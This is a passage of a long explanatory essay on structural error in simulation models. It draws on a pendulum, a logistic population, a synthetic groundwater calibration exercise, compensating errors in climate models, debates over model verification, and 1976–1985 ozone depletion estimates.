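# Structural model error in simulation forecasts: why past performance may not certify future predictions

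## What is structural model error, and how does it differ from other causes of a bad forecast?

A simulation model is a set of equations or rules that a computer uses to calculate how a system changes over time. Weather services use such models to forecast tomorrow's rain, climate scientists use them to estimate warming over a century, and hydrologists use them to predict how far pumping will lower a water table. A model has structural error when its equations have the wrong form, so that no choice of the numbers in them can make the model match the real system. The equations may omit a process or describe it with the wrong kind of formula. *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (2014) defines structural model error more formally as a difference between the model's dynamics and those of its target system.

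Forecasts also fail for reasons unrelated to the form of the equations, and forecasters have decent remedies for several of them. Looking at a model's parts separately shows why structural error is harder to deal with.

### What a model consists of

Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, use a swinging pendulum, which is about as small as a simulation model gets. The state is the list of quantities the model keeps track of, here the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The equations give the rate at which each of them changes:

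dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −γω − (g/ℓ) sin θ

The first line defines velocity. In the second, friction slows the pendulum in proportion to its speed and gravity pulls it back towards the bottom. The parameters γ (the strength of the friction) and g/ℓ (gravity divided by the pendulum's length) stay fixed for a run. Inputs, or forcings, are quantities that the modeller supplies from outside. This pendulum has none, though a hand shaking the pivot would be one. A climate model needs a path of future greenhouse-gas emissions as an input. The run also needs a starting state.

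The computer takes the starting angle and velocity, calculates from the equations how fast each is changing, uses those rates to estimate both values a short time later, and repeats the calculation from the new values. The forecast is the state it reaches after enough repetitions to cover the next minute, or the next century in a climate model.

### Four ways to go wrong

A forecast may be bad because the simulation's starting state is wrong. *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology* retells the best-known case. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a weather simulation from partway through, typing in numbers from a printout. His computer calculated to six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so he entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The second run differed significantly from the first, even though the equations and parameters were the same.

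*Accurate state estimation from uncertain data and models* describes a 1965 paper in which Lorenz suggested running many forecasts from slightly different, equally plausible starting conditions. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble, a term that also covers sets with different parameters or different models. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* (Slingo and Palmer, 2011) illustrates the benefit with the storm of October 1987. Before the storm, the BBC forecaster Michael Fish, who had only a single run to go on, told viewers that no hurricane was coming. In a 50-member ensemble for the same days, a substantial fraction of the runs developed a deep depression.

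The second cause is wrong parameters. Suppose the pendulum's true friction is 0.5 and the modeller has put in 0.15. The simulated pendulum then keeps swinging long after the real one has nearly stopped. Sale and colleagues point out that such an error acts the same way at every instant, so it builds into a systematic bias. The remedy is calibration, or tuning, which means adjusting the parameters until the model's output matches past observations. The modeller could tell from a few recorded swings that 0.15 is too low.

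Longer records generally reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from growth and epidemic models, added noise, and fitted the models to the first stretch of each record, with 500 repetitions per set-up. They measured uncertainty by the ratio of the top to the bottom of each parameter's confidence interval, and this ratio generally shrank as the stretch grew longer. But they fitted the same equations that had generated the data, so the model structure was already correct, and calibration needs a correct structure to converge on the truth.

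Inputs can be wrong as well. A climate modeller has to assume how much carbon dioxide people will emit, because the equations for the atmosphere don't determine it. Past inputs are uncertain too. *Uncertainty*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), notes that the historical effect of aerosols (fine airborne particles) is less well constrained than that of greenhouse gases. Mitchell's 1970 projection of global warming assumed forcings that were too small, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists. The predicted temperature rise was still quite accurate because Mitchell had also made the climate too sensitive to forcing, which offset the first error.

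The fourth cause is wrong structure. For small swings, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so a modeller might well use the simpler term. The simplified pendulum then behaves almost exactly like the real one near the bottom. But a real pendulum goes over the top if it is pushed hard enough, while the simplified one always swings back. As Sale and colleagues write, "no parameter tuning, and no additional data" can make this model represent the missing behaviour. Atmospheric chemists had the same problem before 1985 because their models lacked the reactions that were opening the ozone hole.

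Calibration works on parameters but fails on structure because it chooses among the versions of a model that its equations allow. More data will narrow the choice towards the right version if there is one, and otherwise will single out the least bad version with growing precision. In a talk abstract for a 2018 opening workshop at SAMSI, a US statistics institute, the speaker described reducing errors in parameters and in the current state as "a daunting but tractable task" if there is no structural error.

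Tuning a structurally wrong model can do harm. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, calibrated 34 parameters of an atmosphere model, starting from 100 runs with different settings. They describe two symptoms of structural error. An observation may lie outside the range covered by the runs, or no single setting may match all the observations at once, so that improving the fit to temperature, for example, worsens the fit to rainfall. If the modeller tolerates the mismatch, the parameters drift towards values that compensate for the structural error. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the worst-affected observations from the fit, which protects the parameters but does not correct the equations.

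### A population with a ceiling

A population of 1 grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, in a place that can support 1,000. Its true equation is

dN/dt = 0.5 N (1 − N/1000)

The modeller has never seen the population anywhere near its ceiling and leaves the bracket out:

dN/dt = 0.5 N

Both equations have exact solutions. The model's solution is exponential growth, and the true equation's is logistic growth. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives the general formula.

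Model: N(t) = e^(0.5t)

Truth: N(t) = 1000 e^(0.5t) / (999 + e^(0.5t))

| Year | Model | Truth | Model too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 148 | 129 | 15% |
| 14 | 1,097 | 523 | 110% |
| 20 | about 22,000 | about 957 | about 2,200% |

Dividing the first formula by the second gives the ratio of model to truth, 1 + (e^(0.5t) − 1)/1000. The relative error therefore starts very small and grows almost exponentially. It stays under 2% for the first six years, which is too small for a field count with a 5% margin of error to detect.

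Nobody could find the missing term in that early record, because at a population of 20 the omitted bracket equals 0.98, which is very hard to tell from 1. Even a modeller who suspected a ceiling could not have estimated it from those data. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes more generally that early data cannot identify the ceiling, because logistic growth far below it is effectively exponential. The ceiling can remain very uncertain even when the data reach the middle of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for it in a test on artificial data of this kind.

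If the modeller calibrates the model by tuning the growth rate to match the year-6 count exactly, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.497, and the forecast for year 20 drops from about 22,000 to about 20,700. If the modeller instead waits for the year-20 count and tunes to that, the rate becomes 0.343. The model then gives 7.8 for year 6, when the true population was 19.7, and about 29,600 for year 30, when the real population will be just under 1,000. The extra data are useful because they show that something is badly wrong, but the modeller has to write a different equation because no growth rate will fix this one.

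A second modeller has the right equation but the wrong growth rate, 0.4. That model gives 10.9 for year 6, an obvious error that recalibration removes. A third modeller includes a ceiling but guesses 2,000. This model is off by only 1% at year 6, but at year 20 it gives about 1,830, nearly double the true value. So a wrong parameter can also go undetected in an early record. Unlike a structural error, however, it can be corrected by later counts, which will bring the estimated ceiling down to 1,000, and the forecasts will then be right.

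The border between structural error and parameter error depends on which equations the modeller starts from. Mathematically, the exponential model is the logistic model with an infinite ceiling, so someone starting from the logistic equation could call the mistake a wrong parameter value. The first modeller can't correct it that way, because the exponential equation has no ceiling to adjust.

### Telling the causes apart

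In real systems, the cause of a bad forecast is rarely this clear. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, splits the total error into structural, parameter and numerical parts. The numerical part arises because a computer works in finite steps of space and time. Smyl adds that the split is not unique, since data can often determine only combinations of the parts. A modeller can usually measure only the total error, as *On the concept of model structural error* notes, and that total also includes errors in the inputs and observations.

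*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) shows that a good fit can mislead about why a forecast went wrong. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a model that learned its rules from past weather, and searched after the fact for starting states that would make its forecasts follow the observed weather. The new starting states cut the ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 start dates. When the same states were used in another model, Pangu-Weather, the average error reduction peaked at 21%, so much of the improvement in GraphCast had apparently come from compensating for the model's own faults rather than from correcting the original starting states. Adjusting GraphCast's internal numbers while keeping the original starting states improved its forecasts by a similar amount.

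Their partial remedy is to accept a change to the starting state only when it improves both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. This check would presumably still miss a fault common to both models.

### Hindcasts, forecasts and projections

How strongly a match with observations supports a model depends on what the modelers knew when they ran it. A hindcast is a run over a past period whose outcome they already knew when they built or ran the model. A forecast, in the strict sense, concerns an outcome that nobody knows yet. A projection is a forecast that depends on assumed future inputs, such as how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path. If emissions follow a different path, the projection may be wrong without any error in the model.

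Climate scientists also distinguish forecasts from projections. *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2022) explains that a climate forecast starts close to the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere, whereas a projection can start from any state. A forecast can address whether next winter will bring El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, while a projection can address only how the statistics of El Niño will change.

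Each of these runs needs a benchmark, a simple forecast to compare it with. For weather the benchmark is usually persistence (tomorrow will be like today), and for climate it is often climatology, the spread of past outcomes. Skill is the improvement over the benchmark across repeated trials. Risbey and colleagues say that calling a single forecast skilful is not strictly meaningful.

That requirement is a serious problem for long-range forecasting. A daily forecaster collects 365 outcomes a year. Climate, by the classical convention in the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, is an average over 30 years, so a century supplies only about three separate outcomes. In *To the Physicist Sitting in Darkness*, Smith (2012) uses this difference to separate "weather-like" from "climate-like" forecasting. Users of a weather-like model can learn from its mistakes because it makes many forecasts in similar circumstances.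 In climate-like forecasting, a model is retired long before the outcome is known, and Smith calls the archive of past forecasts and outcomes "very small, arguably empty".

Meanwhile, conditions change. Slingo and Palmer give a small example from seasonal forecasting, where forecasters use hindcasts to correct a model's probabilities. The UK forecast gave a 20% chance of a cold winter in 2009–2010 when corrected against the previous 40 years, but would have given more than 40% if corrected against the previous ten. The shift is much larger for a projection several decades ahead, and Risbey and colleagues regard it as an open question how far success over past decades bears on such a projection.

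A long run of accurate short-range forecasts doesn't show that a long-range forecast will be accurate either, because different errors matter at different ranges. According to Sale and colleagues, errors in the starting state often dominate over short horizons, while errors in parameters and structure tend to dominate over long ones. If the first modeller in the population example issued a new forecast every year for the year ahead, starting each time from the true count, every forecast up to year 6 would be within 1% of the truth. The forecast for year 20 would still be 23 times too high.

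## Why can a model with the wrong structure fit the past well?

The exponential model of a growing population matched six years of counts because the limit on growth that it left out had hardly begun to matter. Several different models may also reproduce the same record, or two errors in one model may cancel for as long as the record lasts. Calibration makes such fits more likely because any combination of parameters that matches the record will do, and the true combination may be only one of many.

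### The argument against "verified" models

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known statement of the problem. They wrote mainly about groundwater and geochemistry, while US agencies were using computer models to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Modellers often called such models "verified" or "validated", and the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can determine this for a model of any natural system.

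Verifying a claim means showing that it is true. They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Everyday claims are open. In their example, someone sincerely says "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home" but goes out in the rain because of a death in the family, which shows that the claim was incomplete rather than false.

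Models are also open for more practical reasons. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water moves through each part of the ground, but hydrologists have measurements from only a few places. Those measurements usually cover a much smaller volume than one model cell, which may be kilometres across, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. Observations also depend on assumptions. For example, geochemists often assume that minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water around them, though many rocks contain evidence that they haven't.

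Any prediction therefore depends on the equations plus many auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often can't tell what. Oreskes and colleagues call a success "a worse dilemma", because more than one combination of equations and assumptions can produce the same output. Scientists call this non-uniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. If two models give the same results for everything that anyone has observed, the modeller can't use those observations to choose between them. A faulty model may even match the observations because two of its wrong assumptions cancel out, and often the modeller can't detect this.

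Anyone who treats a match as proof of truth commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent:

If the model is right, its output will match the observations.

The output matches the observations.

Therefore the model is right.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a wrong model might match as well. Likewise, finding the writer at home doesn't show that it is raining.

Some hydrologists try to avoid this problem by calibrating a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually does poorly on the test, so the modeller adjusts it further, and the second part of the data becomes calibration data too. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They also warn that even a genuine match may not last, because an unnoticed error can grow, as it did in the population example, and the system itself may change. They cite post-audits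 of groundwater models that had matched past data well but later predicted poorly.

Konikow and Bredehoeft had reached a similar conclusion in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) from three cases: the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, bedded salts in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California. They treat a groundwater model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can invalidate but never prove, and they recommend abandoning the words "validation" and "verification". They still think testing is worthwhile because studying a model's errors leads to better models.

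Oreskes and colleagues don't claim that a match is worthless. In their view it confirms a model partially, and the more numerous and varied the matches, the more probable it is that the model's underlying picture of the system is sound. The standard rule for updating probabilities shows why variety matters. For two rival models A and B,

odds of A over B after a match = odds before × (probability of the match if A is right ÷ probability of the match if B is right)

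If the match is equally probable under models A and B, it doesn't change the odds between them. A hundred more observations of the same kind won't change the odds either if both models predict them equally well. An observation on which the models disagree can be enough to strongly favor one of them.

The logical fallacy alone is a weak objection to simulation models because it applies to all empirical science. Oreskes and colleagues accept this and conclude that scientists can never verify any hypothesis, yet people safely rely on plenty of unverified physics. Non-uniqueness and cancelling errors are more serious problems for forecasting, and logic alone can't establish how common or damaging they are. One way to find out is to give modellers an artificial system whose true properties somebody else knows.

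### Nine student groups and an invented aquifer

The hydrologist David Freyberg ran an exercise in groundwater model calibration and prediction with nine groups of graduate students and published the results in 1988. Hunt, Fienen and White (2019) describe the exercise and repeat it with modern software in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” After 30 Years*.

The aquifer existed only in a computer, as a single layer on a grid 10 km long and 5 km wide, with a river and six pumping wells. The students knew its horizontal shape, its boundaries, how the river exchanged water with the ground, and how much each well pumped. They also had water levels from 16 observation wells, with no measurement error. They didn't know the recharge, the rate at which water enters the aquifer from above, or the hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water flows through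 the ground. They knew the aquifer's thickness only at the wells.

Each group had to calibrate a model and then forecast the water levels in the six pumping wells after an engineering project had lined the river channel. The lining made it 100 times harder for water to pass between the river and the aquifer. Freyberg scored the groups on their forecasts, on how close their conductivities came to the true ones, and on how few runs they used. The fit to the observed levels did not count, and each group decided for itself how much weight to give it.

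The models fitted the observed levels with typical errors of 0.06 to 0.37 metres, but their forecasts had typical errors of 1.26 to 7.96 metres. (These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) The quality of a group's fit was unrelated to the quality of its forecast. The group with the best forecast had divided the aquifer into a few uniform zones, while the group with the worst forecast had adjusted the conductivity cell by cell and achieved the best local fit to the observed levels.

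There were only nine groups of students, and they worked by trial and error, so the result might have reflected their inexperience. Hunt and colleagues therefore rebuilt the aquifer and used software to search for the best parameters. In the simplest version, they used one conductivity for the whole aquifer and one recharge rate, and started the search from four different guesses. They then added one measurement that the 1988 students didn't have, of water flow near the aquifer's downstream edge.

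| Calibration | Conductivity (m/day) | Recharge (mm/day) | Error in past levels (m) | Error in forecast levels (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels only, first guess | 13.17 | 0.319 | 0.48 | 4.11 |
| Levels only, second guess | 12.70 | 0.308 | 0.48 | 3.92 |
| Levels only, third guess | 9.40 | 0.234 | 0.49 | 2.52 |
| Levels only, fourth guess | 10.71 | 0.263 | 0.48 | 3.09 |
| Levels plus one flow measurement | 5.35 | 0.139 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
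| True aquifer | 6.69 on average | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |

The four calibrations without the flow measurement fit the past almost equally well, and all of them have far too much recharge. However, the ratio of recharge to conductivity is the same in all four to within 3%, because the water levels constrained this ratio and very little else.

A simpler aquifer shows why. Suppose that a strip of ground of width L drains into a river along one side. Recharge R falls evenly on the strip, and T is the conductivity multiplied by the thickness. In a steady state, the water table at the far side stands above the river by

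height = R L² / (2T)

A modeller who doubles both the recharge and the conductivity gets exactly the same water levels, so no set of water-level measurements could reveal the mistake. But the calculated flow into the river, R × L for each metre of bank, doubles. In Freyberg's aquifer, the known pumping rates meant that doubling both parameters would not give exactly the same water levels, but the two parameters still had a correlation above 0.99. Hunt and colleagues point out that no number of additional water-level measurements would have allowed the two to be estimated separately.

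The mistake matters once the river has a lining. Before that, water passed easily through the riverbed, so the excess recharge could drain away without raising the levels much. Water needs a much larger difference in level to pass through a lined bed, and that difference depends on the amount of water, not on its ratio to the conductivity. This is probably why the forecasts in the table are worse when the recharge is further above its true value.

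The flow measurement brought the estimated recharge to within 0.2% of the true value and cut the forecast error to 0.88 metres, although the fit to past levels became slightly worse. When Hunt and colleagues instead used information from outside the record, setting the software to favour a conductivity near 5 metres a day, the forecast error fell to 0.98 metres. A simple pumping test could have suggested that conductivity.

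Hunt and colleagues also produced a case in which structural error, and not just a shortage of data, made the best-fitting model forecast badly. They let the conductivity vary between 70 points across the aquifer and kept the flow measurement. They gave the model a surface interpolated from the depths at the wells instead of the true shape of the aquifer's base. In one version, the software was also set to favour similar conductivities at different points unless the data supported a difference. That version fitted the observations almost perfectly and had a forecast error of only 0.29 metres.

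Without that preference, the remaining misfit, already tiny, shrank by a further factor of about 650, and the forecast error rose to 1.32 metres. The calibrated conductivities ranged from 0.94 to 32.54 metres a day, while the true values ranged from 2.6 to 10.4. The software was distorting the conductivities to make up for the wrong shape of the base. The usual explanation for such overfitting, that the model has fitted noise in the measurements, doesn't apply here because the measurements had no noise.

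Freyberg's results seemed to favour models with few parameters, but the best forecast in the repeat came from a model with 70 adjustable conductivities. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters matters less than how the modeller handles them. Simplicity also had a drawback, as three of the six true outcomes fell outside the 95% range calculated for the model with uniform conductivity. The calculation treated the aquifer's uniformity as certain because it was an assumption, and the software had no parameter that could vary it.

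The exercise was easier than real work in most respects, because the observations were exact and most of the model's structure was correct. Its one difficulty was that the forecast concerned a changed river. If Freyberg had asked for next year's levels under unchanged conditions, the four calibrations in the table would presumably have given similar and fairly good answers. Non-uniqueness makes forecasts unreliable when they depend on something that the past observations left undetermined.

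### Climate models that warm equally for different reasons

Cancelling errors are harder to catch in climate models because no one can look up the true properties of the Earth's climate. The clearest evidence of them comes from comparing models. A model's climate sensitivity is the eventual warming it predicts after carbon dioxide doubles. A forcing is the push that greenhouse gases, aerosols or other influences give the climate, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and aerosols on balance cool it by a poorly known amount.

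Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, asked how models with very different sensitivities could all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century. Kiehl compared nine full climate models and two simpler ones and found that models with higher sensitivity had lower total forcing. Total human-caused forcing differed by about a factor of two among the models, and much of that difference came from aerosol forcing, which differed by a factor of three. According to extracts in Climate Audit's *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on a blog critical of climate models, Kiehl noted that modellers had no standard historical dataset for aerosols.

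A simple energy budget shows how the trade-off works. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, writes it as

Q = F − T/S

Here F is the total forcing, T is the warming so far, S is the sensitivity in degrees per watt per square metre, and Q is the rate at which the ocean takes up heat. Knutti uses an observed warming of 0.7 °C and a heat uptake of 0.7 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of roughly 3.7 watts per square metre. A model with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C per doubling needs a total forcing of about 2.4 watts per square metre to produce the observed warming, while a model with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C needs only about 1.3. If greenhouse gases supply 2.6 and aerosols are the only other forcing, the aerosols must offset about 0.2 in the first model and 1.3 in the second. Both models match the twentieth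 century, but by definition the second will eventually warm three times as much as the first after carbon dioxide doubles.

At most one of these models can be right, so at least one contains two errors that cancel. Either error may involve more than wrong parameter values. Sensitivity results from many interacting processes, especially in clouds, and many models calculate the effect of aerosols from their own equations instead of taking it as an input. Errors in ocean heat uptake can also offset other errors, because the warming at any time depends partly on how fast the oceans absorb heat, as Crook and Forster (2011) note in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*.

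Knutti repeated Kiehl's comparison with newer models from the third generation of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The correlation between sensitivity and forcing was about −0.5, which Knutti thought was unlikely to have arisen by chance. Nobody can know every decision behind each model, but Knutti found it plausible that modelling groups had chosen forcing data, and decided which uncertain processes to include, partly by how well the results matched observations. Their knowledge of the observed warming could have influenced these choices consciously or unconsciously.

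Aerosols cool the planet by changing clouds in two ways. Only 7 of the 23 models included the first, and only 5 included the second. Knutti used a simpler climate model to estimate what would happen if the omitted cooling were large. With an extra half a watt per square metre of cooling, the simulations no longer matched observed warming, and a full watt reduced the simulated twentieth-century warming to about half the observed amount. To restore the match after the smaller change, the models' average climate sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C, which would mean much greater warming in the long run. Knutti's preferred explanation was that the aerosol effect is smaller than most aerosol models suggest. But if it is large, the agreement between models and observations was "partly spurious".

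*Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios* (Forster, Andrews and colleagues, 2013) found no significant relation between sensitivity and forcing in the next generation of models, CMIP5, and no sign that modelling groups had adjusted their aerosols to obtain the observed trend. Some of the models had a large forcing and warmed too much, a visible error that a group trying to match the record would probably have corrected. This counts against the suspicion that the fit to past temperatures always comes from tuning, but it doesn't rule out cancelling errors inside individual models.

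Forster and colleagues also found that the models' simulated warming up to the present differs mainly because their forcings differ, while their warming by 2095 differs mainly because of the feedbacks that determine sensitivity. The historical temperature record is therefore a better test of the models' forcings than of their feedbacks, which matter more later on.

Compensation appeared again in CMIP6. In *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021), Wang, Soden and colleagues examined 30 models and found that those in which clouds amplify greenhouse warming most also tend to have the strongest cooling from aerosols' effect on clouds. The two roughly offset each other while aerosols and greenhouse gases were increasing. The offset won't last in scenarios where countries clean up their air, because aerosols then fall while carbon dioxide keeps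 rising.

Their method of telling the models apart resembles the flow measurement in the aquifer. People release most of their aerosols in the Northern Hemisphere, so in a model with strong aerosol cooling, the aerosols should reduce warming more there than in the south. Between 1950 and 2000, the two groups of models differed significantly in this contrast between hemispheres but hardly at all in average global temperature, so the contrast might have been more informative than another century of global averages. The observed contrast agreed better with the models that had weak aerosol cooling and low sensitivity.

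Some conclusions hold even when a model's errors compensate for each other. IPCC (2007) explains that studies of what has caused the observed warming look at patterns in space and time and rescale the size of each simulated response to fit the observations. An error in the overall size of the forcing or the response should therefore not affect whether these studies detect a human influence, though it could badly affect a projection for 2100.

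Researchers can observe the cancellation directly in simpler models. An emulator is a small, fast model that imitates the temperature output of a full climate model, and the IPCC used emulators in its Sixth Assessment Report. *Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature* tests a two-layer emulator against CMIP6 models. Because the full model's output serves as the truth, researchers can examine its responses to greenhouse gases and to aerosols separately. The emulator made errors in both responses, and in some periods these errors offset each other, so the emulator looked more accurate than it was. Its total error could exceed 0.5 °C in a single year, and a close fit in one period did not guarantee one in another period or under another emissions scenario.

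### Adequate for what?

One reply is that there is little point in testing whether models are true, because we already know they are false in some respects. In *Let’s not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that modellers should test hypotheses about a model, such as the hypothesis that it is adequate for a particular purpose. This affects which measures of performance they should choose. Parker adds that it can help prevent "confidence creep", presumably the habit of letting success at one task raise confidence in a model's fitness for others.

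A model with structural error can still be useful, and so can one whose errors cancel, as long as they go on cancelling. After the flow measurement, Hunt and colleagues' simplest aquifer model still had a uniform conductivity, which was false, and a flat base about two metres too low on average. Its conductivity was 20% below the true mean, which compensated for the extra thickness. The model was still good enough for someone who needed the levels in the pumping wells to within a metre. Hunt and colleagues caution that the same distortions might do more harm to other forecasts, such as the path and travel time of the water. Similarly, Knutti notes that climate projections for the next few decades are not sensitive to the size of the aerosol forcing, as long as the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stays about the same.

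Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. Researchers working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues asked whether the regulations were adequate. They were also wary of a proposal to relax the performance standard when the data couldn't support it, because someone then has to decide what is acceptable. These objections are fair when people choose a purpose to suit their model, but they have less force when the purpose is fixed beforehand, such as forecasting six water levels to within a metre.

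It is harder to establish that a model is adequate for a forecast before the outcome is known. All four calibrations in the table were adequate for reproducing past water levels, but none was adequate for forecasting the effects of a lined river. To infer from a good fit to the past that a model is adequate for a forecast, a modeller needs a reason to think that the forecast depends on the same features of the system that the past observations tested. Parker's proposal is useful because it makes clear that this reason is missing, but the modeller still has to find it.

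The aquifer example also bears on how narrowly a model should be tested. The waste researchers thought that testing a model in areas irrelevant to compliance would waste resources. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in a variety of settings supports the model's underlying picture. The example supports their view on this point. Because the forecast concerned water levels, a measurement of flow might have seemed irrelevant, but it was the most useful measurement the students could have had.

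### Using the same data twice

Many modellers hold that data used to calibrate a model can't also count as evidence for it, because calibration guarantees the fit. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that the same data can properly be used for both on a Bayesian view, which measures support by how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence.

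Suppose that model A has one adjustable parameter with ten possible values, all equally plausible beforehand, and that five of them reproduce the observed warming. Model B's parameter also has ten equally plausible values, but only one reproduces the warming. The probability of the observation is then 5/10 under A and 1/10 under B, so if the two models were equally credible at the start, A is now five times as credible as B. The same observation also calibrates both models by ruling out five of A's values and nine of B's.

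Under this rule, a model doesn't gain support just by being flexible. If each of a model's ten values produces a different amount of warming, one of them may well match whatever happens, but the model gave that outcome a probability of only 1/10. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a match. Some CMIP5 models overshot the observed warming, and no growth rate lets the exponential population model match the counts in both year 6 and year 20, though a logistic model can match both. Those counts therefore support the logistic structure over the exponential one, even if the modeller also used them to set the growth rate and the ceiling.

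I think that Steele and Werndl are right about the logic, and a blanket ban on using data twice would throw away good evidence.

It gives much less support for inferring future accuracy from past fit. Five values of model A remain consistent with the observation, and their predictions may differ as widely as those of the four aquifer calibrations. Steele and Werndl themselves accept that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted in climate modelling, though they don't attribute this to double use of the data.

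The data also support a model only relative to the alternatives that someone has thought to include. The counts in years 6 and 20 favour the logistic model over the exponential one, but they would fit just as well with a population that levels off near 1,000, exhausts its food and collapses in year 25. The calculation can't give that third model any weight unless someone has included it.

In Knutti's broadly Bayesian interpretation of the CMIP3 climate models, the observed warming has already helped to select the models, so their agreement with it is not an independent test. Sensitivity and forcing should then be correlated across the models, because the warming record constrains the combination of the two more tightly than it constrains either alone. The models' projections still have value as a range of futures consistent with the past. Knutti adds that this requires the structural error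 in simulating global temperature to be small, which simple energy-budget models support but which is formally difficult to quantify. Most of the 23 models left out the same cooling effects of aerosols on clouds, so comparing those models with one another could not have shown how much the omission mattered.

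## How have missing factors overturned simulation forecasts?

For about a decade, the models used to forecast damage to the ozone layer all left out the same process, and observations eventually showed how much it mattered. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that would otherwise harm living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere intact, break apart in the sunlight there and release chlorine.

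Chlorine is a catalyst, so it destroys ozone and comes out unchanged. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 report of the US National Academy of Sciences, gives the cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that entered the first. If each atom repeats this cycle 10,000 times, a gas present at a few parts per billion can control the concentration of another that is thousands of times more plentiful.

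Other reactions remove chlorine from this cycle and store it in compounds that don't attack ozone, mainly hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). The models calculated the balance between all these reactions. Their state was the concentration of each gas at each altitude. Their parameters included reaction rates measured in the laboratory, and their main input was the amount of CFCs people would emit. Most were one-dimensional, with a single column of air representing the whole globe.

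### Estimates from 1976 to 1985

*The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) covers two reports on ozone depletion that the Academy released on 13 September 1976. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, the Academy expected ozone to fall eventually by 2 to 20%, most likely about 7%, if emissions stayed at their 1973 rate. The loss would take 50 years to reach 3.5%. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives the 1976 figure as 7.5% and reports that a later Academy panel had raised it to 16.5%, with half the loss coming in the next 30 years. By 1984 the Academy's estimate had fallen to 2 to 4%.

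Two of the other estimates below, including the World Meteorological Organization's, come from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in an international assessment prepared in 1985.

| Year | Estimate by | Eventual global ozone loss | Emissions assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | National Academy | about 7% | constant at the 1973 rate |
| 1979 | National Academy | 16.5% | continued worldwide use |
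| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization | 5–9% | constant |
| 1982 | Cicerone, for the Academy | about 6% | constant at the 1975 rate |
| 1984 | National Academy | 2–4% | constant |
| 1985 | Johnston and colleagues | 5–9% | constant at the 1980 rate |

Nobody can check these projections, because governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production. The assumption of constant emissions was unlikely to hold anyway. The modeller Donald Wuebbles called it "silly" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*, since production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years.

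The assumed emission rates differ slightly from row to row, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the movement came from the models. Johnston and colleagues report a comparison that holds emissions constant. Almost every year, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used the latest chemistry to recalculate the eventual loss from CFC emissions fixed at the 1974 rate. The result was 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. Because the emissions were fixed, all of this movement came from changes to the model.

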